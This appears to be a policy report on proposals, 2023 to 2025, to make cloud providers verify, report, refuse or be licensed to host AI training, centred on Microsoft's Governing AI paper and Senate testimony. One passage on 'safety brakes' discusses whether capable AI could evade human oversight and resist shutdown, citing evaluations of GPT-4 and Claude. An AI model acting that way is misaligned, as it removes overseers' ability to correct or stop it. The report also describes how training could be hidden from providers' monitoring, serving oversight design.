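# Industry positions on making cloud providers licensed gatekeepers of AI training, 2023 to 2025

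## What a cloud provider can see, report and refuse

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often rent computing power over the internet from cloud providers, which run the computers in their own datacenters. Since 2023 governments, researchers and technology companies have considered regulating AI through these providers. A provider could check who its customers are, tell the government about the largest projects and turn some customers away, and it might need a government license to host those projects. Microsoft proposed licensed AI datacenters in May 2023. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report some of the models those customers train. Cloud companies, chipmakers and AI developers have argued over these ideas since, and much of the argument depends on what a provider knows about the machines it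 rents out.

### Training on rented chips

A training run is the computation in which a developer's software produces an AI model from data. The software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. A single chip is far too slow and has too little memory to train a large model, so the developer spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Slow connections between them leave these expensive chips idle.

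The developer usually rents infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage or networking on which the customer runs software of its own choice. An IaaS customer may use the machines to train a model, forecast the weather or render a film, whereas someone who pays for a chatbot gets a finished product from the company that runs it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines cloud providers as go-betweens for regulators. It calculates that about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed, perform 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). That was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later revoked. Few companies can put that many chips in one place and supply the power, cooling and land, and the upfront cost is very high.

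The research firm Omdia audited 50 specialist AI clouds and found that their networks were becoming the constraint even as they added computing capacity, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI growth exposes weaknesses in neocloud infrastructure* (2026). Training may eventually depend less on a single site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points to start-ups that have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models had at most 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers), which is small by the standards of the large laboratories.

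### What the provider knows

Suppose a start-up based outside the United States rents 2,000 advanced chips for three months through a reseller, a company that buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on under its own contracts. The table shows what the provider would normally know about the work on those chips. It is based on work by Heim and colleagues, who drew on interviews with providers and on the privacy policies of large and small firms.

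| Information | Does the provider have it? | Use to a gatekeeper | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes, for its direct customers | Identity | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Upper limit on computing done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Kind of work | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
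| Activity and memory use of each chip | Some providers collect it | Kind of work, in finer detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data, training settings | No | What the model is | Does not arise |

A cloud provider can use its billing records to estimate the most computing a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours rented and a plausible rate of use. If the start-up's chips are H100s, the limit is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate above, or one-thirtieth of 10²⁶. That is also below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. So the provider can tell from its invoices that nobody trained a model above either threshold on these chips alone.

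A cloud provider cannot tell whether a start-up that rents its chips has rented another 2,000 from each of the provider's competitors. Banks have long dealt with customers who break one large transaction into many small ones to stay under a reporting limit, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly split the training of a model between providers. To catch this, providers would have to pool their records or report them to someone who combines them.

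Invoices also don't show what the chips were doing. The start-up may have trained one model or ten, or it may have run a finished model for its users (inference). Physical traces help because large-scale training tends to keep chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite software that learned from such traces to recognize AI work with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that this is good enough, since the researchers who tested it mostly ran the workloads themselves and a false alarm to a regulator is serious.

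Newer detection results are better, but disguised training is still hard to identify. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2 percent accuracy in identifying training from readings that Nvidia chips supply without slowing down, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The largest machines in the study had eight chips. Training is harder to detect on a cluster of 2,000 chips when the customer wants to hide it, and a provider would be unwise to cut anyone off based on these readings alone.

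### What it normally cannot see

The last row of the table matters most for safety. A provider does not normally see the customer's code or data, so it does not know what the model is for. Two quite different barriers prevent it from finding out.

One limit on what cloud providers can see is what they have promised their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compared the terms of the three largest providers. Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent unless the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. A legislature could override these promises, and the terms already allow for legal orders.

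The other barrier is encryption, which is harder to remove by statute. All three companies encrypt stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys themselves. All three also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while the chips are processing it, so that the provider's own engineers cannot read it. A provider that has sold this service has no readable content to hand over unless it redesigns the product. Lu argues that a law forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, while a duty to disclose routine usage figures would probably survive. No court has tested this law-review argument on AI training, but it closely matches the technical constraints, since providers already hold the usage figures and can disclose them far more easily than content.

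Confidential computing might one day help the regulator too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how protected hardware could confirm a fact about a training run without exposing the code or data. Heim and colleagues' examples of such facts include whether a developer used a certain dataset or ran a certain safety test. They found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

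A provider can still learn a fair amount about a customer from its own business records. In August 2025 The Guardian alleged that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft investigated using records such as financial statements and internal emails, without accessing customer content, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks Some Azure and AI Services for Israel's Defense Ministry*. CTech later reported that those records supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then cut off some services to the unit. Its president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees, and his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* stresses that Microsoft, like any company, decides what it offers and to whom. The case concerned storage and surveillance rather than training,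 but it shows a provider refusing services to a large customer after a newspaper report.

### Know your customer, as banks do it

Most proposals for cloud providers borrow from banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which are decades old. The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a bank must verify a client's identity, identify the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the client) and understand the purpose of the relationship. It screens both client and owner against blacklists and may not deal with anyone on them. Banks investigate riskier clients further, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on the people behind a company. They also question transactions that look suspicious.

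*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud customers who use more than a set amount of computing prove their identity and document their planned AI projects. The provider would log their use and deny large amounts of computing to anyone unverified.

The comparison with banks works well for identifying customers but less well for judging their purpose. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, and money laundering consists of payments. A cloud provider sees how much computing a customer bought, but any danger lies in a model that it does not see. However, Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can host the largest AI projects than can open bank accounts, so a regulator would have fewer firms to supervise.

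### Four duties, one customer

In this debate, "gatekeeper" can refer to a duty to verify customers, report them, refuse them, or hold a license. A company can accept one of these duties and oppose another without contradicting itself, and the case of the start-up with 2,000 chips shows why.

Verifying the start-up means establishing who it is. Its contract is with the reseller, so the reseller holds its name and payment details, while the provider may see only a large order from the reseller. Either the provider must get the start-up's details from the reseller or the law must bind the reseller directly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list what exporters of AI chips should collect in risky cases: registration number, ownership, directors, intended use, and a check against US government lists of restricted parties. The same information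 could be used to verify the start-up. They rate such checks as moderately effective. A front company with a plausible line of business can pass a simple comparison of its business with its stated use for the chips.

Reporting means telling a government agency about the customer without waiting for a warrant. Which customers get reported depends on the trigger. A rule that covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss this start-up, while a rule that covers every foreign customer with more than a thousand chips would include it, along with many firms of no concern. Supporters of reporting can point to Shenzhen University in China, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.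 Verifying the customer's identity might not have exposed it without a reporting requirement, since Amazon could have known exactly who the user was without having an agency to notify.

Refusing means declining the order or shutting off the chips after the work has begun. Providers routinely suspend accounts, and Heim and colleagues class this as highly feasible. Deciding when to refuse is harder, because a provider can act on a name on a list or an instruction from the government, but it cannot see the model and so cannot judge for itself whether the training is dangerous. In the example, it might also have to cut off the reseller, and other customers who have done nothing wrong would lose access too. Ansari adds that a refused customer can go to a provider in a country with looser rules or buy its own chips.

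Under a licensing scheme, a provider would need a license before serving any customer. Heim and colleagues mention bank charters as one model, since an American firm needs a charter to take federally insured deposits. The start-up could train only in a licensed facility, and the regulator could make verifying, reporting and refusing conditions of the license. The regulator could also set security standards against model theft. Heim and colleagues count this protection among a provider's main roles, and the other three duties do not cover it. A provider would risk more under licensing than under those duties alone, because it could not stay in business without its license.

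### Three kinds of license

Companies and officials use the word "license" for three separate permits. A model license would allow a developer to train or release a particular model. A datacenter license would allow a facility's operator to host such models, whoever makes them. An export license allows a company to send a controlled chip to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues export licenses.

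In the example, the start-up would apply for the model license and the cloud provider for the datacenter license. An export license would be needed only to ship the chips to a datacenter in a foreign country for which BIS requires one. The start-up never takes possession of a chip, and BIS long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The permits can still overlap. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS may attach restrictions on cloud use to an export license for chips, so a foreign datacenter could take on gatekeeper duties under American export law without having a datacenter license.

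### The companies involved

The hyperscalers are the largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They already have compliance departments and can spread the cost of new rules over many customers. They also have ties to the developers they would monitor. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google trains large models of its own.

Small hosting and cloud firms provide web hosting, storage and ordinary servers, and few have a customer who could train a large model. A rule written for all infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers would still bind them, so they have reason to care more about how broadly a rule applies than about its AI thresholds.

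Specialist AI clouds, or neoclouds, rent out AI chips and little else. ABI Research, a consultancy, estimates their 2025 revenue from chip rental at $42 billion. A rule that drives away foreign AI customers would hurt their main business. Some neoclouds also supply the hyperscalers. Nscale plans to install about 200,000 Nvidia chips under long-term agreements with Microsoft. Under such agreements, the firm that runs the data center may be two contracts away from the person using the chips.

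Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD sell to all these providers and to their foreign competitors. Limits on who may buy chips reduce their sales directly, while limits on who may rent chips reduce them indirectly because cloud providers order fewer.

Cloud providers would report on the AI developers that rent computing from them. These developers have trade secrets to protect, sometimes from a provider that sells a competing model, and a licensing scheme could leave them with fewer providers to choose from. When a hyperscaler trains its own model, it has no outside customer to verify, report or refuse, so Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to computing that a company supplies to itself.

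## Microsoft's May 2023 proposal for licensed AI datacenters

The idea of licensing datacenters comes from Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper published on May 25, 2023. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote the foreword and presented the paper in Washington the same day. Much of it concerns safety standards, transparency and computing for academics, but two of its five recommendations would have changed the business of renting out computing power. One would have required AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to run only in licensed datacenters, and the other would have applied the same rule to the most powerful AI models, regardless of their use.

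Microsoft wanted a new government agency to run the scheme for powerful models. It also endorsed the call for licensing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made to Congress a week earlier.

### Rules for applications, models and datacenters

Microsoft described AI as a stack of five layers. Applications such as ChatGPT, which people use directly, are at the top. They send requests to a model such as GPT-4 through an application programming interface (API), a standard connection between programs. The software that speeds up training sits below the model, and the datacenter, with its chips and network, is at the bottom. Microsoft proposed different rules for applications, models and datacenters.

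For AI applications, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision.

Microsoft proposed requiring a license to develop or deploy what it called highly capable models, a small class of frontier models. The developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and pass several checkpoints along the way. Experts from inside and outside the company would test the model before release. The regulator would then license the model for permitted uses, and only in a licensed datacenter, where monitoring would continue.

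The datacenter's operator would need its own license, a requirement Microsoft likened to the regulation of telecommunications networks. An applicant would have to show technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. Microsoft didn't define safety architecture, but it probably meant a way to stop AI systems that control infrastructure, which it asked for elsewhere. Compliance with export controls is "potentially" a condition in the text, but a definite one in the chart that summarizes the scheme.

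Under Microsoft's proposal, a developer could use its model license only in a licensed datacenter, so a datacenter operator without a license would lose its frontier customers. The operator could still rent out machines for other work, which makes the proposed datacenter license much narrower than a bank charter.

### Why Microsoft chose the datacenter

Microsoft called advanced datacenters "an effective control point" because developers could not build frontier models without them. It gave the example of its own site west of Des Moines, Iowa, where it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips, and ranked among the world's top five when Microsoft announced it in 2020. In *Governing AI*, a podcast episode of his launch talk, Smith remarked that everyone was discussing GPT-4 but nobody asked where it was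 made, and said it was made in a building next to Iowa cornfields.

The argument for licensing datacenters is stronger for training a model than for running it. Microsoft conceded that running a finished model does not take the highly specialized infrastructure that training does. It also warned that anyone with access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) can easily move them across borders. Someone who steals the weights could therefore run the model in a country without licensing, where the regulator could do little about it. The license would help most by requiring the operator to prevent the theft.

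### The operator's continuing duties

A licensed operator would also have continuing duties. Microsoft offered these as ideas "worth considering", though it stated some much more firmly than others.

| Duty | Microsoft's wording | Kind of gatekeeper duty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from attack and exchange threat intelligence with the developer and regulator | "A special role to play" | Part of holding a license |
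| Know the customers who use a model | "Should", in certain cases such as sensitive uses | Verifying |
| Report computing use that looks like a large training run | "One possible approach" | Reporting |
| Help enforce export controls | "Could assist" | Verifying, and probably refusing |
| Be able to stop AI that controls critical infrastructure | "A critical role and obligation" | Part of holding a license |

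The reporting duty is among the most tentative parts of the proposal and takes up a single sentence. Microsoft did not say how many chips or operations would trigger a report, and it did not limit the duty to foreign customers. An operator could meet the duty using its billing records. The report would lead the regulator to investigate further but would not by itself stop the training.

The list does not include refusing customers. Microsoft did not say that operators should turn away developers they found to have no model license, though one would expect them to. The omission is odd because licensing would make refusal easier. An operator could check a public register for the developer's license instead of having to judge the model.

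### Safety brakes

Microsoft took the name "safety brakes" from elevators. At an exhibition in New York in 1854, Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator, and the brake caught the car. The AI equivalent slows or shuts down an AI system that runs infrastructure such as a power grid, a water supply or city traffic.

The government would decide which systems needed safety brakes. As a starting point, Microsoft suggested systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, act at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm. Software that opened and closed a water company's valves might qualify, but the company's customer service chatbot would not. This route to a license depends on what the AI controls, so even a fairly modest model could need a licensed datacenter if a utility used it to control valves.

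The developer of such a system would build a brake into the application, and the datacenter operator would have a separate way to intervene if that brake failed. An operator can switch off a server, but it does not normally know what a customer's software controls. Someone would have to tell it which machines run the water supply and what happens to the water when they stop. Microsoft expected the companies and their regulators to coordinate closely but did not work out how.

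Microsoft also considered the objection that a more capable AI might get around its brakes. It replied that experts at the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight and resist being shut down. Those tests covered only the models of early 2023, but the objection was about later ones, and Microsoft accepted that testing would have to continue.

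### KY3C and who owes each duty

Microsoft extended the know-your-customer principle from banking into KY3C: know your cloud, know your customer, and know your content. Different companies are responsible for the three duties.

The duty to know the cloud would fall on the developer, which would have to make sure that a datacenter was licensed before training or deploying a powerful model there. This reverses the practice in banking, where the supplier checks the customer. It matters for enforcement because a developer that used an unlicensed datacenter would itself be at fault.

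Under the proposal, the duty to know the customer falls on whichever company deals with the customer directly, whether that is the model's developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. If a hospital buys a chatbot from a software firm that uses an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's cloud, the software firm knows the hospital, but Microsoft may know only OpenAI. Microsoft did not specify who should collect and keep which information in such cases.

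These customers are also mostly people who use a finished model. The customers who matter for finding unlicensed training are companies that rent chips to train one. Microsoft connected know-your-customer procedures to training only briefly, when it suggested that operators with such procedures could help regulators confirm that developers had their licenses.

Knowing the content means labeling AI-generated video, audio and images so the public can recognize them. Microsoft promised to do this for its own image tools. Such labeling has little to do with companies that only rent out machines.

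### Which models would need a license

Regulators would need a way to identify the highly capable models. Microsoft thought the amount of computing used in training was a practical initial measure because it roughly tracks what a model can do, but expected it to become outdated as developers found ways to get the same performance from less computing. It therefore wanted governments to start with a computing threshold and move "in short order" to one based on capabilities that matter for safety and security. It did not propose a figure for either threshold.

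The reasoning is sound, but a capability threshold would be hard for datacenter operators to apply. An operator cannot test a model that it cannot read, so it would have to rely on the developer or the regulator to tell it which work needed a license.

Capabilities are also hard to judge before training. Microsoft wanted developers to give notice before a large training run, when the model does not yet exist. It admitted that even careful developers had sometimes learned the limits of a model's capabilities only by releasing it to a controlled group of users. Regulators could use capabilities to decide what a developer may release, but they would probably still need a computing threshold to decide which training runs developers must report in advance.

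### Does the license cover training?

Microsoft contradicted itself on what a datacenter would need a license for. In its chart, the license is for "training and deployment" of powerful models, but in the text, it proposed licensing the operators of datacenters "used for the testing or deployment of these models". Read literally, the text would let a developer train a frontier model in an unlicensed datacenter and move it to a licensed one for testing.

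Most of the paper supports the wider reading. In the foreword and again just before the sentence about testing, Microsoft referred to the datacenters on which models "are developed and deployed". The suggestion that operators report large training runs would also make little sense if those runs could take place in unlicensed datacenters. And a thief can copy the weights during training, so a security license that applied only from testing onward would start too late. "Testing" may be a slip for "training". A legislature would have to settle the point in any case, because the narrower version would exclude training, the stage at which Microsoft's control point works best.

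### Who could hold a license

Microsoft wrote that a licensee need not be a hyperscaler. A power grid operator or the developer of an advanced model could build its own AI facility and qualify for a license. Developers who preferred to rent would have several licensed vendors to choose from.

Microsoft could not know that several datacenter operators would be licensed, because the number would depend on the cost of meeting conditions that it left governments to write. Physical and digital security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service is expensive, which favors hyperscalers over small AI clouds. Only a handful of developers could afford to build their own facility. The scheme could leave frontier developers dependent on the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, even though it would not formally exclude anyone.

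### One training run through the scheme

Suppose an American developer plans a training run of about 10²⁶ operations on 60,000 H100 chips. Suppose also that the regulator's computing threshold is that number of operations and the license covers training.

The developer notifies the regulator and chooses a cloud provider with a datacenter license. The provider sees 60,000 chips working together for weeks and reports this as a likely training run. The regulator compares the report with the developer's notice. If they match, the training continues. If there is no notice, the regulator can ask the provider who the customer is.

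This comparison is the best argument for having providers report. Without it, the regulator would learn only about developers who obeyed the rules. But Microsoft did not say what the provider should do during an investigation. The provider could keep 60,000 chips running for a developer that might have no license, or it could stop them and perhaps ruin an expensive, legal project.

During training, the provider guards the weights and exchanges warnings about attacks with the developer and the regulator. After the developer passes its checkpoints and the model is finished, internal and external experts test it, and the regulator licenses it for certain uses. The model then goes to licensed datacenters, possibly in several countries, where users can access it. A company that sells access for a sensitive purpose checks who the buyer is. If a water company puts the model in charge of its pumps,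 both the application and the datacenter must be able to stop the model.

The same developer could avoid much of this by splitting the run between two providers so that neither saw enough computing to report. If the developer trained in its own datacenter, the notice and the report would come from the same company, so comparing them would prove little. This also applies to Microsoft when it trains its own models.

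The developer could also go abroad. Microsoft recognized that domestic rules would not be enough, and it wanted licensing to give countries with shared aims a basis for cooperation. It did not say whether an American developer could use a foreign datacenter, or whose license that datacenter would need. The paper also omitted penalties, fees and how long a regulator would have to decide on an application. Microsoft presented the scheme as early ideas that would need more work, but a cloud company could not have estimated its compliance costs from the paper.

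### The editions for Japan, India and Britain

Microsoft later published versions of the paper for particular countries. The Japanese edition of *Governing AI* refers to a G7 statement of September 2023, and the Indian edition followed India's data protection law of the same year. Both editions repeat the model license, the datacenter license with its conditions, KY3C and the suggestion about reporting large training runs nearly word for word, and both keep the phrase "testing or deployment" unchanged.

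In May, Microsoft wrote that effective enforcement "will require" going down to the datacenter. In the Indian and Japanese editions, it wrote "will ultimately require." The added word may suggest that datacenter licensing could come later, but it is weak evidence, because Microsoft still promised India its support for such licenses.

Microsoft also called for an international framework, modeled on civil aviation, under which a system certified as safe in one country would count as safe in another, just as an airplane can fly from Tokyo to New York without refitting. This would help developers that sell the same system in many countries. It would not solve the problem of unlicensed datacenters abroad, because countries would recognize the certification of the AI system, not of the datacenter where it was trained.

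The softening is clearer in the British edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI*, which appeared after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Microsoft called for "new regulations and licensing" for powerful models in the original summary, but only for "new regulations" in the corresponding British sentence. The British edition still included "obligations" for datacenters but omitted the detailed list of operator duties and the suggestion about reporting training runs.

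In the British edition, Microsoft kept the chart, with licenses for both models and datacenters, and still wanted AI that controls critical infrastructure to run only in licensed datacenters. It listed support for a licensing regime among its commitments. It also proposed that the G7 countries include licensing for highly capable models in a voluntary code, which each country would then write into its own national system.

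Some of the change is probably abridgment, since the British edition covers AI governance in about a dozen pages. Politics may also have played a part, because the British government planned to work through its existing regulators and Microsoft welcomed that plan for AI applications. A demand for a new licensing agency would have fitted badly with it. Whatever the reason, a British official who read only the main text would have had a much vaguer idea of what a cloud provider was supposed to do.

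### The AI Access Principles

In February 2024 Microsoft published its AI Access Principles, 11 voluntary promises made mostly to developers who build on its cloud. Microsoft (2024) introduced them at the Mobile World Congress trade show in Barcelona as principles for operating its AI datacenters and other AI assets.

Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces 11 AI Access Principles* summarizes all 11 principles, which include neither licensing nor customer checks. The closest principle is a promise of physical security and encryption in Microsoft's datacenters, which overlaps with the security conditions of the proposed license. But Microsoft made this promise voluntarily, and no regulator would inspect the datacenters or withdraw permission to use them.

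The purpose of the principles explains much of the difference. According to Reuters' *Microsoft announces principles to foster innovation, competition in AI* (2024), the principles might ease rivals' and antitrust regulators' worries about Microsoft's market power, which its partnership with OpenAI had increased. Microsoft therefore promised to make its AI infrastructure widely available, let developers sell directly to their own customers, and let them take their data to another cloud. Because Microsoft was accused of being able to shut out its rivals, it had little reason to advertise a scheme in which it would check those rivals and perhaps turn them away.

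Licensing is absent from the Access Principles, but this is weak evidence that Microsoft had given it up. The principles are promises about its own conduct, whereas it had asked governments to impose licensing on the whole industry. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft also promised not to use developers' data or models to train its own models. A licensed operator would need safeguards of that kind, and probably wider ones, because it would be monitoring companies whose models compete with its own.

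## How other companies answered the licensing idea in 2023

Congress was already discussing AI licenses when Microsoft published its proposal on May 25, 2023. Nine days earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and disagreed about whether AI needed a licensing agency. The subcommittee's two leaders had drafted a licensing framework by the time Microsoft and Nvidia testified there in September.

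Most of this debate was about licenses for AI models. Press accounts of the May hearing mention no license for datacenters, but Microsoft had not yet published its plan for one, so neither Altman nor Montgomery should be counted as rejecting it.

### OpenAI and IBM in May

Altman asked for a new federal agency that would license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). When Senator Lindsey Graham asked him about the agency's powers, Altman said he would support one that could grant companies operating licenses and revoke them if the companies broke its standards, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023).

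A license for a model differs slightly from a license to operate a company. Revoking the first would stop one product, while revoking the second could close the business. Either way, the developer needs the license. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines, so OpenAI would have had to apply, and Microsoft would have had no new duties as its cloud provider. The agency also would have had no reports from cloud providers to help it find a developer that never applied.

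The law firm Pillsbury lists Senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, along with Graham, as supporters of the idea of an agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's plan to license foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, was not ready to become law. Altman had changed his position considerably by May 2025, when he told senators that regulation should not slow the industry down.

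Montgomery disagreed with Altman in May 2023. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", as SecurityWeek quotes her. IBM called this precision regulation. She also thought existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, so a banking regulator would deal with AI that decides on loans and a medical regulator with AI that reads scans.

IBM's approach is attractive because these agencies already have inspectors, legal powers and some knowledge of what can go wrong in their field. It works less well for a general-purpose model that nobody has put to use yet. While a developer is training such a model on rented chips, there is no loan or scan to regulate, so a cloud provider would have nothing to verify or report. IBM's principle therefore weighs against licensing datacenters, though this is an inference from Montgomery's remarks about uses and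 regulators.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee. In September 2023 they circulated a framework outlining a future bill. Blumenthal described it at the September 12 hearing, which *Transcript* records in full (Miller, 2023). The framework would require companies engaged in high-risk AI development to have a license, and an independent body with expertise in AI would oversee them. It also called for export controls, disclosure when people are dealing with AI, and liability when AI products cause harm.

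GeekWire describes the framework's licensing part as a registration and licensing process for companies that develop AI for high-risk applications. "High risk" could refer to a powerful model with no particular purpose, which was Altman's concern, or to a modest model that makes medical decisions, which was closer to IBM's. Blumenthal did not list a license for datacenter operators among the framework's main elements.

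He did, however, want cloud providers to verify their customers and, in effect, to refuse some of them. Near the end of the hearing, he pointed out that most AI companies rent their computing and that a rented machine could be used to get around export controls. He said a provider that leases out a supercomputer must make sure its customer is not the Chinese army.

Microsoft had mostly wanted companies to know who was using a finished model, while Blumenthal was thinking of customers who rent the computers. His requirement would catch a foreign military that trains its own model, and it needs no licensing agency. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, but Congress passed none.

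### What Microsoft asked for in September

Brad Smith supported the framework and asked for more than Blumenthal had outlined. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) again called for licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the datacenters. He was the only company witness at the two hearings to propose a datacenter license.

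The testimony partly clarifies whether the datacenter license in Microsoft's May paper covered training. Smith wrote that the license should ensure the safe "development and deployment" of these models, and development would normally include training. But at the hearing he described the datacenter layer as the place where models and applications "are actually deployed", so it was still unclear whether the license would cover only deployment.

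He was firmer about customer checks, at least in one passage, where he listed a know-your-customer requirement among the conditions an operator would have to meet to get a license. Earlier in the same document, he had said only that it "might be appropriate" to require operators to know who was using a model in high-risk or sensitive cases. If the firmer passage reflects his position, an operator that neglected its checks could lose its license.

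Smith's testimony kept the idea that developers would give advance notice but dropped Microsoft's earlier suggestion that operators be required to report likely training runs. Without those reports, a regulator would have had nothing to compare the developers' notices with.

Smith's answers also suggest what Microsoft meant by "safety architecture", a term it had not defined but which was one of the conditions for the datacenter license. When Hawley asked how Microsoft protected children who used its chatbot, Smith described a safety architecture with two parts. A classifier identifies dangerous questions, such as how to blow up a school, and a set of hidden instructions then stops the model from answering them. The term may therefore cover filters on what a model does, as well as a switch that turns the model off.

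Microsoft can easily run such filters on its own chatbot because it processes every question. Filtering is much harder when a customer rents bare machines and installs a model on them, because the provider does not normally see that customer's content. If the license required such filters on rented machines, providers would have to change what they sell.

### A license to train or a license to deploy?

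Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it or using it, and who would hold it. Smith answered that it should mostly be "a license to deploy", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*.

Smith compared licensing to aviation certification. Boeing may build a new airplane, but the Federal Aviation Administration must certify it before an airline can fly it. Similarly, a developer could build a future model, which Smith called GPT-12, but would need a license before releasing it. Microsoft would not need a separate license each time it put that model into an Office product. For training, Smith suggested only that developers might have to tell an independent authority when a large run began and ended.

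This scheme is milder than a license to train, and it lets an agency test a finished model instead of relying on the developer's plans before training. But a developer could use a dangerous model inside its own company without ever releasing it. The scheme also relies on datacenter security to prevent theft before release, which is another reason for the datacenter license to cover training.

IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* reports that Smith wanted licensing and enforcement to cover companies that use models as well as those that develop them. He told Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios but would not solve every problem. He said the Food and Drug Administration, rather than a licensing agency, should keep approving drugs, and that every agency would have to learn to assess AI in its own field.

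Microsoft and IBM both wanted sector regulators to handle ordinary uses of AI. They disagreed about a small class of very capable models. Smith thought these needed their own agency because one such model can write software, draft a proof and help a chemist, and no single sector regulator is responsible for all of that.

### Nvidia's case against a chokepoint

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, accepted licenses for some AI products. In *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), he noted that people already need licenses to fly, practice medicine or run a bank, and wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need them too. In his opening statement, he said these services "could" face such requirements "when necessary". In both cases the license would depend on what the AI is used for, and he did not mention licensing datacenters.

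Dally was more doubtful about controlling how models are made. He argued that no nation, "and certainly no company", controls a chokepoint for AI development. He wrote that American chips might be the cheapest to run and the easiest to use, but that developers abroad had other options. At the hearing he added that chips are useful largely because of the software written for them. If foreign developers could not buy American chips, he said, they would adopt another country's, programmers would write software for those, and the United States would lose its lead.

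This argument is aimed chiefly at export controls, which directly reduce Nvidia's sales. A license for American datacenters would not stop Nvidia from selling chips abroad. But the argument also matters for licensing, because Microsoft's case depended on datacenters being a control point. If developers can easily get equivalent chips and facilities in countries that don't require licenses, licensing American datacenters would do very little to control AI training.

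Nvidia's supply chain is strong evidence against Dally's position. When Hawley asked him afterward what an invasion of Taiwan would do to the company, Dally (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record* that Nvidia would have to find other sources for "a wide range of components and services". The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips for both Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. A developer that switches from Nvidia to AMD therefore still depends on the same factories and machines.

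Dally is right in the narrow sense that no single country controls all of chip production. The United States designs the chips, Taiwan makes them and the Netherlands supplies the machines, but the three countries can control production together. Controls can still matter when other chips are available. A training run on 60,000 chips is already very expensive, and a developer that must use slower, less efficient ones needs more of them, along with more power and a larger building. Controls can delay and limit such a project without making it impossible.

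Others in the industry took the opposite view to Nvidia's. A week before the hearing, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then the AI developer Inflection, called Nvidia's chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint" (Gordon, 2023). He wanted Washington to use them to make other countries follow its rules on AI. The idea was still current in June 2026. In Senate testimony that month on chips and export controls, Feith (2026) referred to the "principal chokepoint in the AI race" and warned that the advantage would last only if American and allied policy preserved it. Both Feith and Dally, who had warned about foreign competitors, thought the lead could be lost, but they disagreed about whether controls would protect it or hasten the loss.

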